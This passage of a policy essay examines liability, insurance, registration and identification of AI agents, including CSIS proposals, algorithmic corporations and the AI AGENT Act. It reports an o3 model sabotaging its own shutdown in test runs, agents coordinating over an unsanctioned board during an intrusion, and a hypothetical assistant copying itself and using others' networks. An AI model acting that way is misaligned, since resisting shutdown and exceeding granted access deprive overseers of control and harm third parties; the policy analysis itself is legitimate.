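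One widely quoted measure exaggerates insurers' retreat from AI risks. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, it marked coverage as available in 13, limited in nine and excluded in 90. But an injury policy wouldn't normally cover biased hiring, whether a person or an AI did the hiring, so many of the 90 exclusions have little to do with AI. Firms could still insure against some risks, including injury and property damage from AI defects. That would help the heater's victims, although ISO's main exclusion took effect later, in January 2026.

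Specialist insurers have instead expanded their cover for AI. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, so either limit would cover the refund desk's $12 million loss. In November the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). Coalition, a cyber insurer, followed in December with policy additions that confirm and widen its AI cover (Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). Some other products would not help the shop. For example, an AXA XL policy addition covers firms that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

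The Hugging Face intrusion made insurers more cautious. In *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026), Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience told Claims Journal that many had "really tapped their brakes" since then. Yet global cyber insurance prices fell by 4% in the third quarter, the thirteenth consecutive quarterly fall. Insurers are evidently still competing for ordinary cyber business, so their hesitation seems to concern AI itself. The thin audit trails that Li warns about also make insurance for AI agents hard to price.

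### The CSIS proposals

CSIS traces the retreat to a test that insurers have used since 1982, which lists nine conditions for an insurable risk. Generative AI fails three of them. The possible losses are too large, and insurers know too little about how their customers use AI. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, naming the size of the average loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another. It makes four proposals:

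1. The federal standards agency NIST would run a database of AI incidents. Firms could report ordinary failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and the law would require reports of severe failures in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. State and federal insurance officials would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
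3. Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, with private insurance and an industry-funded pool paying first.
4. Governments would license private bodies to verify AI systems against common safety standards.

The database and the declarations would help whether or not insurance became compulsory. Pooled reports from many shops could reveal a danger that no single shop would see for decades. But the terms of reporting matter. Regulators give some protection to pilots who report near misses, and CSIS would also shield reports from use in lawsuits. That could keep the burned customer from getting the evidence she needs.

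Licensed verification needs more caution. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report. Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, much as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that governments would license the verifiers, and that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at stake.

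The reply is weaker if verification also reduces liability. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a verified system's maker or user was not liable for the risks the verifier had checked. Victims could overcome this only with strong evidence that the maker or user had committed deliberate misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden risks found later. Insurers would pay fewer claims and have less reason to check the verifier's work. Premiums would fall partly because victims were bearing more of the harm. Connecticut has chosen a milder version, a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027 in which verification counts as evidence in court.

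### When no insurer will sell the cover

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. This applies to firms that have a lot to lose or whose customers insist on proof of insurance, but much less to judgment-proof firms, which have little reason to buy insurance. Without a mandate, exclusions could therefore discourage wealthy, careful companies from using AI agents and leave the work to firms that cannot pay for accidents.

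A mandate would stop those firms too, but it would amount to a ban if nobody sold the required cover. In the main example, a ban would save society $30,000 a year by keeping the clerks. If the agent's chance of a large loss were only 0.1%, a ban would cost society $78,000 a year. Insurers who could not tell this safer agent from the one in the main example might charge both for a 1% risk. Full cover would then cost $120,000, and the shop would reject the safer agent even though insurance was available.

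The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to "prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. The new policies support this view, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. A legislature could first require cover for high-risk tasks, in amounts that insurers already sell, and raise the minimum as the market grows. Cover of $10 million per firm looks attainable for a task like the refund desk's, at least until many firms need it against a failure of the same model.

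Public money could cover losses too large for insurers. A report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI outlined a scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS would add federal money above both. If the government charged nothing for this cover, taxpayers would take on part of the unpaid harm. Suppose the government paid, without charge, the part of the shop's large loss above $5 million. The victims would receive full compensation, but the agent would cost the shop only $520,000, less than under the $5 million mandate alone. A fair charge of $70,000 for the government's share would bring the agent's cost back to $590,000.

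A compensation fund could also pay victims who have no legal claim. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) propose one for harm that nobody could have foreseen, or that would be too expensive or complicated to pursue in court. They model it on the guarantee schemes that protect the financial system, and want the AI industry to fund at least part of it. They prefer this to strict liability, which they think would punish innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise describes no-fault compensation as a way to help victims of AI agents quickly without deciding who was to blame.

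How the fund raises its money determines whether it affects the shop's choice. If taxpayers finance it under existing law, the shop still pays only $470,000 for the agent and replaces its clerks. A levy of $1.20 on each request the agent handles would raise $120,000 and bring the agent's cost to $590,000. Like a developer's charge for each use, it would also stop the shop from offering the appliance answers. But a uniform levy, like a flat premium, would give the shop no reason to pay for the engineer's tests. To give it one, the fund would have to charge less for agents that had passed the tests, which would require the information that insurers lack.

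## Registering and identifying AI agents

Levies on AI agents, insurance requirements and strict liability rules work only if someone can identify the firm responsible. It is usually easy to connect an employee to an employer, for example by a clerk's name or a delivery van's number plate. An AI agent may leave behind only a message or a broken window. Suppose the appliance shop starts delivering spare parts by drones flown by an AI agent. A drone drops onto a parked car, cracks the windscreen and flies away. The car's owner may have a good claim against the shop, but she doesn't know whose drone it was. If another drone hits her car a month later, she can't tell whether the same agent was flying it.

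The Hugging Face intrusion raised the same problem on a larger scale. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own. METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Another operator might have kept quiet and left the victim to work out who was responsible.

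### How much tracing adds to liability

Suppose the shop's drones cause $50,000 of expected harm a year, $30,000 from the shop's own carelessness and $20,000 from accidents that are nobody's fault. The table shows what the shop pays if victims can trace 40% of the harm to it, and if a register raises that share to 90%.

| Liability rule | Share of harm traced | The shop pays | Unpaid harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
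| Negligence | 40% | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Negligence | 90% | $27,000 | $23,000 |
| Strict liability | 40% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability | 90% | $45,000 | $5,000 |

Registration makes existing liability enforceable but doesn't create new liability. Under a negligence rule, $20,000 of the harm would go unpaid even if victims could trace every drone. Strict liability without a register would still leave $30,000 unpaid.

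A register would change almost nothing at the refund desk, because customers already know which shop they wrote to. The AI agent's liability advantage there would remain $100,000 a year.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. The records show that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it, and the small agents no longer exist.

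The FBI first needs "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible person or company. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. The difficulty is partly missing information and partly that anyone who uses AI agents risks being sued, and so has a reason to keep them hard to trace.

"Thick" identity distinguishes one persistent agent from another. The law would need it in order to penalise the agents themselves, which Arbel and colleagues think will be necessary when no human could realistically have prevented the harm. A penalty has to reach all the agents that share a goal, and no others. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty if she doesn't care about Anna. But if the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing either one alone won't work, because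 she can hand her money to her sister first.

That group is hard to identify for AI agents. Copies of one model may share a goal or compete with each other, and models from different companies may work together for an hour and then shut down. An agent can also change piece by piece as its developer updates the model, its instructions and its memory. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down than when they told it to allow "yourself" to be shut down. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that what a model treats as itself may not match the product name on a register.

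Compensation requires only basic identification. The car's owner needs the shop's name and doesn't have to work out what kind of entity the AI pilot is. Distinguishing agents matters more for safety records. If the developer replaces the pilot's model overnight, the old model's good record is weak evidence of how safe the new one is, so a register should show which version was running and when it changed.

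### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A person forms the A-corp and discloses that they own it. Any later change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The A-corp gets a unique number. Like an ordinary company, it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
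3. The owner chooses an AI manager and gives it the A-corp's private key, a secret code for signing the A-corp's actions digitally.
4. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. A drone pilot's token might let it make deliveries in one town and spend up to $100 on charging.
5. When an agent acts, it presents its token. The other party checks the signature against a public register and confirms that the token covers the action.
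6. Each signed action leaves a record. An investigator can follow it from the token to the manager's key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

Web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way, billions of times a day.

The law would treat anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. An employer can argue that an employee was acting outside the job, but the A-corp could not argue that an agent had exceeded its instructions. The rule is stricter than employer liability in that respect, but it establishes only whose act it was. The car's owner would still need a rule that made the act wrongful, or one that made the A-corp pay even if it was not.

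Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's ownership of property. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and computing power. A manager that controls these will therefore share full control only with agents whose goals match its own, and will avoid torts because damages would use up its resources. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals.

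The theory describes companies that don't yet exist. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties, but responding to a penalty in a simulation is much easier than running a business for years. The mechanism would also have little effect at a refund desk, where the agent answers messages and owns nothing. And it gives AI agents resources that a deceptive one could save up for a harmful purpose. The reply is that a court can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, whereas an agent without an A-corp would look for resources in less visible places.

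### Whether limited liability would be a new shield

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability by default, so owners could lose only what they had invested. That could give the refund agent a new liability shield.

Suppose the shop is strictly liable for both its clerks and its AI agent, and could pay for the rare $12 million loss. The clerks cost it $560,000 a year and the agent $590,000, so it keeps the clerks. If the owner then moves the agent into an A-corp with $500,000 of capital, the 1% chance of the large loss costs the owner $5,000 a year instead of $120,000. The agent now costs the owner $475,000 a year, so the owner replaces the clerks with it, and the victims bear the other $115,000 in expected annual losses.

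Arbel and colleagues answer that limited liability is still liability. Courts can also make owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") if an A-corp has too little capital, if its owners mix its money with theirs, or if it conceals a fraud. Anyone who ordered a wrongful act, or carelessly built the agent that caused it, would remain liable too. These doctrines would cover the crudest abuses. But $500,000 would look ample for a refund desk in 99 years out of 100, so a court might well decide that the A-corp had enough capital. The owner could also withdraw the profits each year. Arbel and colleagues mention, while discussing another point, that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down.

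They also argue that making the owner pay deters nothing if the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm, but liability can still influence the owner's decision to use the agent at all. Akey and Appel's study of polluting subsidiaries found that emissions rose after the parent companies gained more protection from liability, which suggests that shielding the owners of agents could also lead to more harm.

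Arbel and colleagues' better argument is that limited liability would encourage people to register. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes limited liability as an incentive, with veil-piercing as a backstop and requirements that vary with the risk. But Arbel and colleagues expect registration to become compulsory eventually, and firms need no reward for doing what the law requires. They are open to extending owners' liability, even without limit, if experience shows that A-corps need it.

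A legislature that kept limited liability could require each A-corp to carry insurance. If the premium were fair and the refund agent's A-corp had $500,000 of its own capital, the owner would prefer the clerks only if the A-corp had to carry more than $8.5 million of cover. Without an insurance requirement, a register could make owners easier to find while reducing what they owe.

### What a register would hold, and who would check it

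The register Arbel and colleagues describe would hold each A-corp's number, its owner, its public keys (the codes others use to check its signatures) and the limits on what each agent may do. An entry might limit an agent to trading in one market, up to $10,000, until a certain date. A supplier could confirm the agent's authority in well under a second, whereas checking whether a human representative can bind a company may take days.

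They doubt that enough firms would register voluntarily. Some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and some customers want anonymity because they are breaking the law. They would therefore require AI agents to present credentials for any economically significant action, and businesses and platforms to check those credentials. People shopping for themselves would face no new checks.

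A duty to show credentials in transactions would not help the car's owner, because she had no transaction with the drone. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers can't choose who injures them and give this as a reason for compulsory registration, but registration alone would not show her the drone's identifier. An AI agent that operates in public would also have to display or broadcast its identifier, as cars display number plates.

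The proposal is less clear about who could learn the name of an agent's owner. It calls for ownership to be on the public record, but it also compares the system to credit cards, where a shop sees that a card is valid and the bank reveals the holder only if the law compels it. The choice matters for small claims, because the car's owner will not hire a lawyer to get a name over a $400 windscreen. A register could release the name to anyone who reports damage and gives a time and place, and withhold it from people who are just curious.

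The signed records could be the best evidence of which agent acted. But a shop that stores its own records could discard any that hurt its case, and storing them with the register would give it a detailed history of everyone's business. The shop could instead keep the full log and send the register a digital fingerprint of it each day. The fingerprint would expose later changes without revealing the contents, and a court could order the shop to produce the log.

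### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as a consumer protection measure for online commerce that also aims to increase competition. The bill would require large platforms to let users' AI agents act on the users' behalf, on the same terms as the users themselves.

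Senator Mark Warner's office had published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in June. It covers agents that a user has authorised to deal with a platform with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers. It would not cover the shop's refund agent, because that agent works for the shop on the shop's own website. But if a customer sent a personal AI agent to buy a heater on a large marketplace, the agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC.

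Under the draft, the FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft doesn't say whether the agent may operate in the meantime. The FTC can deregister a provider whose agent breaks the act's duties on privacy, loyalty and care. A platform can refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the user has withdrawn consent. NIST would identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity, its registration and the user's permission.

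According to an AI Frontiers overview of proposed standards for AI agents, many are under development, but the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents is still missing.

The one-page summary *AI AGENT Act*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, promises a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". Sellers could easily trust a listing too much if the provider had only vouched for itself. Independent certification would justify more trust, and the draft bars any certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. This only partly addresses the worry that verifiers go easy on the companies that pay them, since a body with ten clients still has a reason to keep each of them happy.

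The draft's rules on records suit users better than victims. An agent must keep real-time records of what it does and show them to its user on request, unless the user has told it to delete them. Suppose a customer's agent sends a shop a forged receipt. The customer can read the record or have it deleted, but the draft gives the shop no right to see it. This protects privacy in ordinary shopping, but a register meant to support liability would have to keep records of dealings with outsiders for some period, even if the user wanted them deleted.

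Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when a registered agent does something its user never authorised, or when an agent can legally bind its user. In their example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a much more expensive room than the user expected. The hotel could confirm that the agent was genuine, but the consumer, the hotel, the platform and the provider would still have to argue under existing law over who pays.

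The draft requires agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, a duty that contracts cannot waive. But the FTC would enforce it, and no clause lets an injured outsider sue. The draft leaves state law in place except where the two conflict. It also requires a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

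The bill also doesn't address agents that take over a user's browser and act as if they were the user. This gap could defeat the register, because the platform may never learn that it is dealing with an agent and so has no reason to ask for a registration.

### Agents that nobody answers for

Suppose someone downloads an AI model that anonymous programmers have altered, sets it up on a rented server to sell appliance advice, pays two years' rent under a false name and disappears. A customer follows the advice, her kitchen burns down, and she cannot find a deployer or a developer.

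Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* presents a 2026 article by Shruti Rajagopalan about AI agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. Rajagopalan finds that agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail in these cases because nobody is there to bear the responsibility. Rajagopalan separates these cases from two easier ones, where one firm builds and deploys the agent, or where a separate developer and deployer are both known.

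Making the agent a legal person wouldn't solve this. For two thousand years the law has given legal personality to things that aren't human, including corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. Each has acted through human officeholders whom authorities can locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without any legal status and sometimes without any human in charge. Personhood alone would let the customer name the agent in her lawsuit, but there would be nobody to pay her. Rajagopalan writes that it would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation."

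This criticism applies less to the A-corp because it has an owner and some assets, though its manager is software, which no court can question under threat of prison. Rajagopalan's own remedy borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension. For the shop's drones, these could be an entry in a register, a number on each drone, a way to check the number, insurance, a history of the pilot's software and an authority that can ground the fleet.

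These layers work well for operators who comply. The person who rented the server under a false name would not register, so the law would have to act through the companies the agent depends on. A hosting company could refuse to run an unregistered agent, and a payment company could refuse to handle its money. Arbel and colleagues suggest making businesses jointly liable if they fail to check an agent's credentials. The burned customer could then sue the host. This would be a new liability rule in addition to the register, and it would need limits because a host can't easily tell an agent from any other program.

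A model running on someone's own computer doesn't need a host, so the remaining options are to block its payments and its access to platforms, and to compensate victims from a fund, as New Jersey did for people hit by uninsured drivers. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports on another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which focuses on stopping agents rather than finding their owners. The bipartisan bill, from September, seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Shutting an agent down prevents further harm but doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done.

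### False identities, foreign operators and small firms

A digital signature proves that an agent had a key, but doesn't prove that it had a right to use it. If a thief steals a shop's key and uses it to defraud suppliers, the A-corp rule, taken literally, would make the shop's A-corp responsible. That gives companies a strong reason to guard their keys and cancel stolen ones quickly, but an exception seems fair for thefts that careful security would not have prevented. A borrowed identity is harder to detect, because a firm could pay someone with no money to register as the owner of its agents, and every signature would be valid. The register would therefore have to check who controls and profits from an agent instead of relying on self-attestation.

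Foreign operators raise a similar difficulty. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise each other's registers, as they recognise each other's companies, and expect access to American customers and computing power to persuade foreign firms to comply. That incentive should work for a foreign retailer that wants lasting business in the United States, but it will do little to stop a fraudster who needs only one payment. Even when an operator registers honestly, the victim may learn only the name of a company her own courts can't reach, unless the operator must also keep insurance or assets in her country.

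Publishing an agent's permissions could also reveal business secrets. A supplier who can read that the shop's buying agent may spend up to $10,000 knows how high to push the price. The register should show only whether a particular purchase is within the agent's authority, as a card network approves or declines a payment without disclosing the customer's limit.

Registration burdens small operators most. If registering an agent and maintaining its records cost $5,000 a year, the appliance shop would pay 5 cents for each of its 100,000 refund requests, but a shop with 2,000 requests would pay $2.50 for each. Warner's draft also counts a user who runs their own agent as a provider, so a hobbyist whose homemade program reorders groceries through a large platform's interface would have to register with the FTC.

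Arbel and colleagues mention a lighter version that would cover only high-risk fields, such as finance and health care, and activities that endanger strangers, such as driving. This is better than exempting small firms, which are often the least able to pay for a large loss. The lighter version could exempt the shop's refund desk, because customers there already know whom to sue, and still cover the shop's drones.
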